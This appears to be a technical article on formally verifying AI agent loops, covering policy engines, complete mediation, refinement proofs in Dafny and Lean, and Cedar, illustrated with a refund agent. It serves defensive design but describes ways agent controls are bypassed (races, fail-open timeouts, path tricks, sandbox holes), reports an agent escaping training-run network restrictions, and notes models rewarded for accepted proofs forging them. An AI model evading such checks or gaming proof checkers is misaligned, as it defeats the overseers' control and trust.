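# Formal verification of AI agent loops: which properties of policy engines and audit journals are worth proving

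## The agent loop and what it means to prove something about it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise written specification on every input the specification covers. Engineers have applied it for decades to processors, operating-system kernels and cryptographic code. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them take actions such as running commands, editing files and paying out money. Nobody can currently prove that a language model will choose its actions well, but the model is only part of an agent. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything except the model, including the loop that calls it, the tools, the permission checks and the memory.

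The harness is ordinary software, so people can specify it exactly and prove things about it. Its two most important components when an agent could do damage are the policy engine and the journal. The policy engine takes a proposed action and returns allow or deny. The journal is the lasting record of what the model proposed, what the engine decided and what happened next.

### One pass through the loop

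*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The software collects the instructions and the conversation so far into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model either answers the user, which ends the exchange, or requests a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), most popular agents, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, share this core design. The smallest harness that Barbaste and colleagues examined implements it in roughly 100 lines of Python, and its only safety controls are limits on cost and on the number of steps.

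A loop with a policy engine and a journal has more stages. Take an agent that handles refund requests for an online shop:

1. The harness assembles the prompt context: the shop's instructions, the customer's message and the results of earlier steps.
2. The model returns text, which may contain a request to use a tool.
3. A parser turns the request into a typed action, a value of fixed shape such as refund(order 1182, $60), or rejects it if it does not fit.
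4. The policy engine takes the action, the policy (the written rules) and the decision state (recorded facts about earlier steps, such as the day's refund total), and returns allow or deny.
5. On allow, the harness carries out the action. The action has an effect, meaning a change or disclosure outside the agent's own process.
6. The harness writes the proposal, the verdict and the outcome to the journal.
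7. The harness updates the decision state and adds the outcome to the next prompt context.

Designs differ on the order of the last three stages, and the order affects how they handle failures. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a runtime that checks every tool call against a formal policy and records a reservation before the tool runs. If the payment service then times out, the journal already shows an attempt with an unknown outcome, and the engine can refuse to pay the same refund twice.

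Only the second stage needs a language model. The others can be deterministic code, which always returns the same output for the same input, though in shipped products they often are not. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex's permission controls include a model acting as approval reviewer, and that Gemini CLI uses a model-based check for runaway loops that starts after thirty turns. *From Translation to Superset* (2026) describes a Python port of Codex that sends each tool call through pattern matching on configuration, then a risk assessment by a second model, then a question to the user. A proof can cover the pattern matching. If a denial at that step is final, the proof holds regardless of the second model's output.

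The decision state must also be stored outside the prompt context. Bolin explains that Codex replaces a conversation with a shorter version once it passes a size threshold. A refund total recorded only in the conversation might be lost. *ActGov* (2026) separates the decision state from the context by giving the model the whole history and the engine a finite set of records extracted from it.

Telling a model the rules does not guarantee that it will follow them. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compared two similar loops, one with its limits enforced in code and one with its limits stated in the prompt. In the second, one phase ran to 67 iterations against a limit of 30. Only three runs used prompt-based limits, too few to estimate how often such overruns happen.

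### The refund agent's four rules

The shop's policy reads:

- Rule 1: the agent may issue a refund of up to $100.
- Rule 2: a larger refund needs a recorded human approval for that order and that amount.
- Rule 3: refunds in one day may not exceed $500 in total.
- Rule 4: once the agent has read a customer's identity document, it may not send data outside the company.

Commercial versions of this exist. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* describes a refund tool whose only argument is a whole number of dollars, and a policy engine that sits at a gateway outside the agent's code. The rule, written in AWS's open-source policy language Cedar, permits a refund when the amount is under 1,000. The engine denies any request that no rule permits, and logs its decisions. It can evaluate this rule from the request alone. Rules 2 to 4 depend on past events, but according to AWS's *Understanding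 Cedar policies*, a Cedar decision depends only on the request and the context and tags supplied with it. Somebody therefore has to record the approvals, the running total and whether the agent has opened a document, and supply them to the engine each time.

### The loop as a transition system

Proving anything about the loop requires a mathematical model of it, usually a transition system. This consists of a set of states, an initial state, and a relation that defines which states can follow each state under each action. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) models an agent framework this way, but each step also emits an event representing what is visible to the outside world. A refused action is still a step, but its event has no effect.

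For the refund agent, a state needs three entries: *total*, the dollars refunded today; *approvals*, the set of order-and-amount pairs a human has approved; and *id_read*, true once the agent has opened an identity document. With refund amounts restricted to positive whole dollars, the policy engine is this function:

```
refund(order, amount):   allow if (amount ≤ 100 or (order, amount) in approvals)
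                                  and total + amount ≤ 500
send(recipient, text):   allow if recipient is inside the company or not id_read
read_id(customer):       allow
anything else:           deny
```

An update function gives the next state. An allowed refund adds its amount to *total*; an allowed read_id sets *id_read* to true; a denial changes nothing. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) does the same on a larger scale for agents that run shell commands. It defines eleven abstract actions, such as reading, copying and uploading, and specifies how each changes the security labels on files and on the agent's working memory. The label on working memory serves the same purpose as *id_read*.

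A trace is the sequence of states and actions in one run:

| Step | What happens | Verdict | *total* | *id_read* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refund(A, $80) | allow | $80 | no |
| 2 | refund(B, $300) | deny, no approval | $80 | no |
| 3 | a manager approves (B, $300) | | $80 | no |
| 4 | refund(B, $300) | allow | $380 | no |
| 5 | refund(C, $100) | allow | $480 | no |
| 6 | refund(D, $40) | deny, total would be $520 | $480 | no |
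| 7 | read_id(customer E) | allow | $480 | yes |
| 8 | send(outside address, text) | deny | $480 | yes |

The manager's approval in step 3 and the reset of *total* at midnight are also transitions, although the model has no part in either. If a formal model of the loop omits such steps, proofs about it will apply to a different system from the one that runs.

Writing the rules down this way also exposes a gap. Nothing removes an approval after use, so the agent could pay order B's $300 again the next day without breaking Rule 2 as worded. Sankar and colleagues close this gap in their own system by binding each confirmation to one exact proposal and allowing it to be used only once.

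### Invariants, safety and liveness

An invariant is a statement that holds in every state the loop can reach, such as "*total* is at most 500". A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a finite trace is enough to refute it. Every invariant gives a safety property, but safety properties can also concern the order of events. Rule 4, for example, forbids sending data outside only after the agent has read the document. Storing *id_read* in the state lets us check this rule one step at a time, which makes it much easier to prove.

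A liveness property says that something good eventually happens, for example that every customer who asks for a refund eventually gets an answer. No finite trace refutes it, since the answer might still come. Adding a deadline, say two days, turns it into a safety property. Liveness needs separate attention because an engine that denies everything satisfies all four rules. Sankar and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem when they gave agents permission to read but not to write on DTap, a benchmark of attacks that plant hostile instructions. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.9% of cases instead of 57.9%, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The conflict is sharper in the refund agent. Customers are outside the company, so once the agent has read E's document, Rule 4 forbids it to reply to E at all. The engine can only refuse actions, so the shop has to have somebody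 else answer E.

### How one proof covers runs of any length

A trace can be arbitrarily long, so nobody can check every trace. Instead, we can use induction to prove that *total* never exceeds 500, by showing that it is within this limit at the start and that no single step can take it over.

At the start, *total* is 0. Now suppose *total* is at most 500 before a step. A denial, a message, a document read or a manager's approval leaves it unchanged, and the midnight reset makes it 0. The only other possible step is an allowed refund. The engine allows one only if *total* + *amount* ≤ 500, and the new *total* is that sum. Every step therefore keeps *total* at most 500, so the limit holds after any number of steps. The proof doesn't depend on why the model proposed the refund, so it holds for any action of the permitted type (the arbitrary-model assumption).

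The shop cares about money, and *total* is only a number in memory. To prove that the shop pays out at most $500 a day, we add a second statement, that the amount actually paid never exceeds *total*, and prove both together by induction. Most of the work in real proofs goes into this kind of strengthening. It also reveals requirements on the code, such as whether *total* should go back down if a payment fails halfway. *Agenra* (2026), an authorization system with a core verified in the proof assistant Lean, keeps the charge when an admitted call fails. This wastes some budget but ensures that the amount paid still never exceeds *total*.

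The induction also requires each step to perform the check and the update as one indivisible move. Several of the harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied run tool calls in parallel. If *total* is 430 and two $60 refunds reach the engine together, each check computes 490 and passes, and the shop has paid $550. *Agenra* prevents this with a lock that blocks the next call until the system has processed the previous result. A proof about the model of the loop does not apply to code that lacks the lock.

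### Solvers, model checkers and proof assistants

An SMT solver, such as Z3, takes a logical formula over numbers, strings and similar data and searches for values that make it true. To check a step of an induction, one asks the solver for values where *total* ≤ 500, the engine allows the refund, and the new *total* exceeds 500. If a programmer had compared *total* instead of *total* + *amount* with the limit, the solver could return *total* = 450, *amount* = 100. If no violating values exist, it returns "unsat". *Schwarz* (2026), a system in which agents construct program proofs, treats an unsat result as proof that the checked condition has no violating case, but accepts a claimed violation only after replaying it on the real program. Solvers need little human help, but on hard formulas they may run out of time before finding an answer. Dafny, the language Moon and Varshney use, generates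 such queries from annotated code, and checking each path through their small framework took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

A model checker explores the reachable states of a finite model and reports a trace to any state that breaks the property. It suits the parallel-refund problem because it tries every interleaving of two requests, including those a tester would not think of. The result holds only for the finite model, which might allow three orders and five possible amounts. Each added variable also multiplies the number of states.

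A proof assistant checks a proof that a person or another program has written. Lean is a proof assistant and also a programming language, so the policy engine and the theorems about it can be in the same source code. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every inference, so it is safe in principle to let a language model write the proofs. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), coding agents write proofs for Coq, another proof assistant, and resubmit after each rejection. Only Coq's kernel checks whether a proof is correct. Proof assistants can handle statements about unbounded traces that automatic tools can't, but they require more labour.

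The kernel belongs to the trusted base, the set of components a proof assumes to be correct without proving them. In July 2026 a repository appeared with a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, reports that the kernel accepted it because of a flaw in how it handled certain type definitions, and that an independent checker, nanoda, accepted it too. Lean's release note partly corrects the second point, stating that nanoda did not share the flaw and that the forged proof exploited an unrelated bug there. Developers fixed the kernel within days. Such a forgery has to be constructed deliberately, so an engineer proving a refund limit by hand is unlikely to produce one by accident. A model rewarded for getting proofs accepted is more likely to produce one, which is a reason to recheck machine-written proofs with several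 up-to-date checkers. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a related risk, that a proof that relies on running compiled code adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base.

### How a proof differs from a test

A test runs the program on chosen inputs. AWS's tutorial tests its refund rule with two amounts, $500 and $2,000, and both give the expected verdict. The tool's schema sets no lower bound, so the condition "under 1,000" also permits a refund of minus $400, a case neither test covers. A solver asked for a permitted amount below zero would return one immediately, though this would not show what the payment code would do with it.

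A proof covers every input its statement mentions, but nothing beyond that statement. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a compression library written in Lean, with a theorem that decompressing a compressed file returns the original for any file under one gigabyte. The blog's author had an AI agent test the library with more than 105 million automatically generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified application code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, on which every Lean program depends. It also found a way to crash the archive parser, which had not been verified.

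### When a property is worth proving

Proofs take effort to write and more to maintain, so it makes sense to check first whether the property can be stated exactly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) names two conditions for enforcement guarantees: a policy language with precise semantics and, typically, a well-defined vocabulary of actions. "Refund only honest customers" is too vague to meet these conditions. Rule 4 meets them only after somebody decides whether a refund instruction to a bank counts as sending data outside the company. Even numeric limits can be written incorrectly. AWS's explanation of Cedar states a requirement of "$500 or less" but gives a policy that tests for less than 500, which refuses a refund of exactly $500.

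The failure must also cause serious harm. The shop may never recover a wrong payment, and it cannot recall an identity document that has left the company. A badly formatted journal entry does little harm if nobody notices it for a while.

Testing works better against random faults than against an attacker, because testers are most likely to have tried the inputs that occur most often. An attacker looks for the input nobody tried, and can send fifty refund requests in the same second to hit a gap of a few milliseconds between check and update. Finding such inputs is also getting easier. The attack on the compression library took a weekend, with one person supervising.

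Last, the code must stay stable long enough for the proof to be worth the effort. Barbaste and colleagues compared eight harnesses at two dates one quarter apart, and three of their earlier general observations needed substantial revision. OpenHands had moved its loop to a different repository, and Codex had split up its main source file. A proof about a whole harness would need constant repair. A function that compares a sum with a limit changes far less often, and it is small enough to keep separate from the rest. Agents that write proofs will reduce the work of repair, though the evidence so far comes from small targets. Moon and Varshney's automated pipeline used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens of model text per run, and the agent framework it verified offers the model four kinds of action.

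## Whether every action passes through the check

A policy engine can only stop actions that reach it. If the refund agent has a second route to the payment service, the $500 limit does not apply on that route, even with a proof that the engine enforces it. Complete mediation is the property that no effect occurs unless the policy engine has allowed the exact action that causes it.

### The reference monitor

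In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some of them would write programs to attack it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a reference monitor. This is a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what its user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

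- The mechanism must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, did not meet these requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but to read or write a device the program had to call the operating system, which mostly ran with that memory check switched off. The operating system was also too large to serve as the reference monitor itself. With its supporting software, it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Anderson also doubted that testing could establish whether a system was secure. Every known team of hired attackers had broken into its target, and a failed attack would have left the system's security unknown.

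An agent harness can have the same weakness if the engine checks every refund but the agent also has a tool that runs scripts with the harness's permissions. By Anderson's reasoning, programs that bypass the check become part of the security mechanism, so the script tool and everything it can run would also have to be tamper-proof and fully analysed.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists complete mediation as one of its design principles, meaning that the system must check every access to every object for authority.

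### Complete mediation as a property of traces

To prove complete mediation we need to state it about traces. Let allow(*a*) be the event that the engine allows action *a*, and effect(*a*) the event that *a* happens in the outside world. An action includes its arguments, so refund(B, $90) and refund(B, $900) are different actions. The property is then:

```
for every action a, at every point of every trace:
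    number of effect(a) so far  ≤  number of allow(a) so far
```

Every effect therefore comes after an allow for the same action with the same arguments. Counting the events also prevents one allow from covering two payments. There may be more allows than payments, since a payment can fail after the engine allows it. This is a safety property because a finite trace with more payments than allows refutes it.

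An engine that allows every action satisfies this definition, so the shop also needs a separate proof that the engine's verdicts are correct.

### The model as a procedure with no body

Moon and Varshney give the most complete proof of this kind for an agent loop. In Dafny, they declare the language model as a method with return type Action and no body. Because the method has no code to analyze, Dafny has to check the rest of the program for every possible Action, which is how the arbitrary-model assumption is expressed in a verification tool. For the refund agent, Dafny would have to consider a refund of a million dollars, the same refund requested a thousand times in a row, and an outside message straight after every document read. An attacker who plants instructions in a customer's email can make the model choose a bad action, but the proof already covers that action.

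Moon and Varshney use the term "boundary event" for the externally visible event of each step, such as a payment. The policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) on the state before the step, the action, the event and the state after. For the refund agent, part of it could require that if *e* is a payment of *x* dollars for order *o*, then *a* is refund(*o*, *x*) and the new *total* is at most 500. Because this condition compares the event with the action, it can require the amount paid to equal the amount requested, which an invariant on the state alone could not do.

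### Refinement

Real code is too detailed for people to judge its safety easily. Moon and Varshney therefore use two transition systems, an abstract one short enough to read and a concrete one that describes how the program operates. Refinement is a proof that every concrete step matches a permitted abstract step.

Take an abstract refund system whose state is one number, *total*, and a concrete one that keeps a table of the day's refunds in cents. We need a relation between states, R, and a relation between events, Q. Here R holds when the table's sum in cents is 100 times *total*. Q pairs an abstract payment of $60 with a request to the payment service for 6,000 cents on the same order. The proof then has to establish three conditions:

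- **Initial states match.** The two starting states are related by R. An empty table corresponds to a *total* of 0.
- **Steps match.** From any pair of related states, for every concrete step under an action *a* there is an abstract step under the same *a*. The resulting states are again related by R, and the two events by Q.
- **Safety carries over.** If the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the matching concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

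Suppose a programmer multiplies by 1,000 instead of 100, so that refund(C, $60) produces a request for 60,000 cents. The abstract system can respond to this action only with a $60 payment or a refusal, and Q does not relate either one to a request for 60,000 cents. The second condition therefore fails, and Dafny rejects the proof.

The soundness theorem applies when the abstract system satisfies its policy for every sequence of actions and the concrete system refines the abstract one. Every step of the concrete system then satisfies the concrete policy, whichever model supplies the actions.

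To prove it, we take any run of the concrete system with any model and record the actions the model chose. We start the abstract system in its initial state, which matches the concrete initial state by the first condition, and give it the same actions in the same order. By the second condition, each concrete step has a matching abstract step, so by induction the abstract run matches the concrete run throughout. We assumed that the abstract policy holds for all sequences of actions, so it holds at every step of this run, and the third condition transfers it to the concrete run. The proof also covers models that choose at random, since each run still contains one particular sequence of actions.

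### The proof for PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow agent is a graph of processing steps, and the loop moves along whichever edge matches the latest action. They proved that in every run, each recorded file read is of a file under a configured folder, each recorded tool call uses a tool on a permitted list, and the number of steps stays within a limit.

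As in the earlier refund total proof, the properties had to be strengthened before induction would work. For example, the strengthened invariant also requires the length of the recorded history to match the step counter. Dafny then compiles the verified loop to Python, where a small adapter replaces the bodyless method with a call to the real model.

These properties are modest. The second one restricts which tools the agent calls but not their arguments, so a shop that put its refund tool on the list would get no limit on refund amounts. The theorem would support such a limit, but somebody would have to write it into the policy and prove it. The published lemma on file reads requires that the path "StartsWith" the name of the folder. If this is a plain text comparison, the path /work/../secrets satisfies it for the folder /work, although an operating system would resolve that path to a location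 outside it.

Language models wrote the specification and the proof in a seven-phase pipeline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the source code, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the synthesis. The pipeline maps the agent's paths, extracts its interface, generates a specification and proof for each path, checks their quality, runs Dafny, classifies any failure, and repairs the proof.

One danger is that a model with access to the code will write a specification that merely describes what the code does, which the code then satisfies trivially. To prevent this, the phase that writes the safety property sees only the interface and a template of properties. Each specification then has to pass three checks:

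- Dafny can parse it and check its types within thirty seconds.
- If the pipeline replaces the invariant with a nearly empty one and deletes the proof steps, Dafny rejects the result. If Dafny still accepted it, the specification would be demanding almost nothing.
- If a model inserts a plausible error into the proof file, Dafny rejects that too.

The evidence is four runs on two small agents. Every path passed the three checks and the final proof. The runs that let the property writer see the code used 25 to 56% more tokens than the others.

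The second agent nevertheless revealed a gap in the checks. It retrieves documents from an approved list and records them in a field called docs_read, which had no equivalent in the template. Without access to the code, the model treated document reads as tool calls, so the rule about permitted tools applied to them. With access to the code, it noticed the mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty. "Every recorded tool call is permitted" was then true only because no tool calls were recorded, and all three checks passed. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each property concerns something that can occur in some run. In the shop example, the same mistake would be to prove that no recorded refund exceeds $100 for a program that never records refunds.

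### Effect exclusivity

The theorem is about events in a transition system, while the shop is worried about money leaving its account. To connect the two, Moon and Varshney assume effect exclusivity: every outside effect available to the agent goes through the typed interface and appears in the formal model as a boundary event. Dafny cannot check this assumption, because it concerns everything outside the program. The paper's tests of the compiled Python do not establish it either. Given a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, the loop recorded only permitted events, but an effect that bypassed the loop would not appear in that record.

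PocketFlow runs as ordinary Python, which can usually open files and network connections directly. If any code in the process can read the payment service's key from an environment variable, effect exclusivity is false and the proof guarantees nothing about what the shop pays.

A proof of effect exclusivity gives almost no protection if a permitted action type is too broad. For example, if one of the permitted actions is "run this shell command", a single command can do nearly anything. The policy would need to distinguish commands by what they do, which Sistla and colleagues attempt by tracing them.

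Where the check sits affects how plausible it is to assume that every action passes through it. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a program that runs in a separate process from the model, between the model's client and the server that runs its tools. The paper claims that ARM has all three of Anderson's properties, but complete mediation follows from its description of a deployment with no other path to the tools. *Kairos* (2026) objects that monitors in this position observe only the actions an agent declares. Its own monitor runs on the host machine, at the point where data enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment, and detects effects regardless of which tool caused them.

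A typed call contains the order and the amount, but a monitor lower down, on the host, might have to reconstruct them from a network request. *Kairos* states that its monitor can only approximate where data came from, and that allowing only release or refusal would either block legitimate work or let attacks through. It therefore adds a third verdict, under which the monitor holds an effect back while the agent continues provisionally. For refunds, where the set of actions is small and known, a typed gateway with strict isolation seems the better choice.

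*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) defines precisely what isolation has to achieve. The agent attaches a machine-checkable proof to each tool call, and a program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct. The paper assumes that the agent affects the protected system only through calls the Airlock accepts, that a tool receives nothing from the agent except the input fixed at the start of the call, and that the agent's further computation cannot influence the call while it runs. Under these assumptions, it proves that anything that can happen during a call with an agent present could also happen with no agent running. An engineer can therefore analyse each tool once for all agents.

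The analysis fails if the agent is not isolated. For example, an agent with its own access to a mailbox could delete messages while a tool was reading it. If the tool's description covered everything any agent might do, including violating the contract, no call could be proved safe. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore recommend running the agent in a sandbox with no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials, and no network route except, if necessary, to the model's provider.

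Other people can still use the account even if the agent is perfectly isolated. If an employee issues refunds directly from the payment service's website, the shop can exceed $500 a day while the agent's engine works correctly. Enforcing Rule 3 for the whole shop requires every refund to pass through the same counter. Ciliberto and colleagues call this custody of the resource and treat it separately from isolation of the agent.

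### The trusted base and the need for a sandbox

The proof assumes that several components are correct. Most of the following come from the list that Moon and Varshney give, with faults that the proof would miss in the refund agent:

| Trusted component | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Concrete policy | The limit reads $5,000 instead of $500 |
| Relations between abstract and concrete states and events | Q pairs a $60 payment with a request for 60,000 cents |
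| Parser and adapter that supply typed actions | They pass on a negative amount where the type allows only positive ones |
| Dafny's verifier and compiler | The compiled Python omits a comparison |
| Effect exclusivity | A script tool can read the payment key |
| Python runtime, operating system and hardware | A flaw lets the agent write to the engine's memory |

A mistake made before the check, such as a parsing error, can waste a request or give a customer the wrong refund, but it cannot break the policy. If the parser misreads "$90" as $900, the engine refuses the refund because that amount alone exceeds the daily limit of $500. The proof covers this case because the model could have output a request for $900 itself. The proof does not protect against mistakes in code that runs after the check.

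A sandbox supports the assumptions in the last two rows by restricting the agent's process to certain files and network addresses, so that code which bypasses the typed interface can reach little. *Agenra* shows why this matters for tampering. Its Python layer relies on object identity within one process to keep the agent away from protected functions, and the paper states that this does not isolate arbitrary Python code.

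Sandboxes have flaws of their own. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that lets a process gain privileges it should not have. Researchers disclosed it in April 2026, after it had been in the kernel for nearly a decade. Network restrictions can fail too. In September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

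A sandbox also cannot replace the engine, because if it lets the agent's process connect to the payment service, it will allow a request for $900 just as it allows one for $90.

### Three ways the refund agent can fail

A small piece of code between the engine and the payment service can provide complete mediation. It stores at most one permitted action at a time:

```
start:           permit := none
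on proposal a:   permit := a       if the engine answers allow(a) in time
                 permit := none    otherwise
on execute:      if permit = none, do nothing
                 otherwise  a := permit;  permit := none;  perform(a)
```

To prove the earlier counting property, we strengthen it to an invariant. Let *p*(*a*) be 1 if *permit* is *a*, and 0 otherwise. The number of effect(*a*) events plus *p*(*a*) never exceeds the number of allow(*a*) events. All three quantities start at 0. When the code accepts an allow, the number of allows rises by one and the sum rises by at most one. A denial or a timeout cannot raise the sum. When the code executes *a*, *p*(*a*) falls from 1 to 0 and the number of effects rises by at most one, so the sum does not grow. The proof assumes that perform(*a*) causes effect(*a*) at most once and causes nothing else, that no other code causes effects, and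 that the steps run one at a time.

The harness can pay a $900 refund when the engine approved only $90. Suppose it sends a parsed action, refund(B, $90), to the engine, then builds the payment request by parsing the model's text a second time, and this second parser drops the decimal point from "90.0". The engine has added only $90 to *total*, so it will go on allowing refunds after the shop has exceeded its daily limit. The invariant that rules this out is that every payment of *x* dollars for order *o* has an earlier allow for refund(*o*, *x*). The code above maintains it by taking the arguments from *permit* and never parsing the model's text again.

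*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the same idea to actions with many fields. The software first converts the proposal into one standard record, the action manifest. The action can run only if the permissions for its individual fields, for its content and for making the call at all refer to this same manifest. In 400 test episodes with a coding agent, no unauthorized action got through, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. These tests do not prove that the code after the check is correct. Even *Agenra* depends on its Python layer to run exactly the call that its Lean core checked.

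**One approval used twice.** A manager approves a $200 refund for order B, and the agent pays it at ten o'clock and again at eleven. The total is $400, so Rule 3 permits both payments. The engine has issued an allow for each, so complete mediation holds, and the fault is in how the engine handles approvals. The remedy is to give each approval a serial number and keep two sets, *issued* and *spent*. The invariant is that an approval outside *spent* has paid for nothing, and an approval in *spent* has paid for at most one refund. An allowed refund above $100 must use an approval for that order and amount that is in *issued* but not in *spent*, and the engine moves the approval to *spent* before the payment starts. Every step preserves the invariant because no step removes an approval from *spent*.

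The order of these operations matters because if the program marked the approval as spent after the payment and crashed in between, the approval would still look unused when it restarted. *Agenra* proves the corresponding theorem for what it calls permits. Every protected call uses up one unused permit that matches its exact operation and arguments, and the permit stays used even if the tool fails. The match is so strict that if the agent recomputes a summary and gets identical text, it still needs a new approval to send it. In the shop, a manager would have to approve B's refund again after a failed payment, which is a reasonable tradeoff for never paying twice.

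The theorem limits how often the agent's software starts the call. If a network library automatically retries the request, the customer may still receive $400. Santos-Grueiro likewise excludes exactly-once delivery by outside services from his claim. The shop can send the approval's serial number with the request and have the payment service reject duplicates, but the payment service then becomes part of the trusted base.

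An action can bypass the check if the loop treats an engine timeout as an allow. The engine normally answers within a few milliseconds, but a programmer who doesn't want an outage to hold up customers may write code that goes ahead if no answer arrives within two seconds. An attacker can then send enough requests to slow the engine down and have a large refund paid without a verdict. The loop prevents this if it maintains the invariant that *permit* is either none or an action the engine has explicitly allowed. A timeout, a crash or an unreadable reply then leaves *permit* at none, so the system fails closed. Saltzer and Schroeder call the underlying principle fail-safe defaults, which means that access requires explicit permission, not just the absence of a prohibition.

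The harness can also misapply a late reply. Suppose the engine allows refund(A, $80), but the reply arrives after the deadline, when the harness is already waiting for a verdict on refund(B, $300). If the reply contains only the word "allow", the harness may apply it to the $300 refund. Each reply therefore has to identify the proposal it answers. Failing closed also means that no refunds go out while the engine is down, and complete mediation doesn't guarantee that the engine will come back.

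### Whether the guarantee depends on alignment

Moon and Varshney claim that their guarantee does not depend on alignment, meaning whether the model has the goals its developers intended. This is true of the theorem, because none of its premises concerns the model's goals, and a hostile model produces sequences of typed actions just as a helpful one does. The shop can therefore replace its model without repeating the proof.

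They also argue that the guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable, because the match between specification and running code is a property of deterministic software. This is harder to accept for a deployed system, whose sandbox may have a hole. The hole does not depend on the model, but a more capable model is more likely to find it, and a model with bad goals has more reason to look. The deployed guarantee is therefore independent of alignment only if the sandbox holds against a model that is trying to escape.

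The alignment of the model that writes the proof may also matter. In the PocketFlow pipeline, a language model generated the relations between abstract and concrete states, which are part of the trusted base. Dafny checks that the proof is valid given these relations, but it can't check whether they describe the real system. Unless a person reads them, anyone who relies on the proof is also relying on the competence and goals of the model that wrote them.

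The guarantee covers conditions on actions, arguments, events and state. It does not cover harmful content inside a permitted action, such as a lie in a message to a customer, or ensure that refunds go to people who deserve them. A model working for a fraudster could pay out five $100 refunds every day, or $182,500 a year, without breaking any of the four rules.

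## Whether the policy engine decides as its language says

Complete mediation guarantees that every payment follows an allow, but a faulty engine can allow a payment that the policy forbids. Engine correctness is the property that the program always returns the verdict its policy language prescribes:

```
for every set of policies P, request q and set of facts F:
    engine(P, q, F)  =  meaning(P, q, F)
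```

Here *meaning* is the verdict given by the language's written semantics, which define what every expression evaluates to. The property covers bad policies as well as good ones, so if the manager writes $5,000 where she meant $500, a correct engine enforces a limit of $5,000. The shop has to check each of its policies for such mistakes, but the engine's developers can establish the engine's correctness once per release for all its users.

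Proving the equation requires a precise definition of *meaning*. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) compares seven authorization languages and lists no formal semantics for Rego, a popular one. For Cedar, the AWS language in the earlier refund example, the developers wrote the semantics as a program in Lean. People can read the program as a definition, prove theorems about it and run it.

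### Three refund rules in Cedar

A Cedar request consists of a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a context, a record of other facts such as the refund amount. The engine also receives data about entities, such as users, orders and the groups they belong to. Each policy either permits or forbids, and it matches a request if all its conditions evaluate to true. The engine returns Allow if at least one permit policy matches and no forbid policy matches, and otherwise returns Deny.

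Rules 1 to 3 of the shop's policy could look like this:

```
A:  permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
    when { context.amount <= 100 };

B:  permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
    when { context.approved };

C:  forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
    when { context.total + context.amount > 500 };
```

The harness sets *approved* to true if it finds an approval for that order and amount. We can then evaluate four requests by hand:

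| Request | *total* | *approved* | A (permit) | B (permit) | C (forbid) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund(A, $80) | $0 | no | matches | | | Allow |
| refund(B, $300) | $80 | no | | | | Deny |
| refund(B, $300) | $80 | yes | | matches | | Allow |
| refund(D, $40) | $480 | no | matches | | matches | Deny |

The order of the policies doesn't matter, because evaluating one policy has no effect on another and the verdict depends only on which policies match. In a language where the first matching rule determines the verdict, putting A above C would allow the last refund.

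### What AWS proved in Lean

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes Lean models of three components. The evaluator computes a policy's conditions, the authorizer combines the results into a verdict, and the validator checks policies for mistakes before use. The authorizer collects matching permits and matching forbids in separate lists. It returns allow if there is at least one matching permit and no matching forbid, and deny otherwise.

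The proof that a forbid overrides any permit is therefore short. If a forbid policy matches, the list of forbids is not empty, so the test fails and the verdict is deny, whatever the list of permits contains. The team also proved that the authorizer allows a request only if a permit matches, and that reordering or duplicating policies does not change the decision.

These theorems are weaker than they might seem. Because there are only two possible verdicts, "every allowed request has a matching permit" just restates denial by default. An authorizer that denied every request would also satisfy all four theorems. The Lean definition excludes such an authorizer, so the definition is the full statement of correct behaviour, and somebody has to read it. The evaluator and authorizer together are 897 lines long.

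To decide faster, an engine with thousands of policies uses an index to pick out those relevant to a request. If it wrongly left out policy C, a denial would become an allow, so the team also proved that an omitted policy could not have matched. Cutler and colleagues found that this selection made authorization 10 to 18 times faster on average on examples with many policies.

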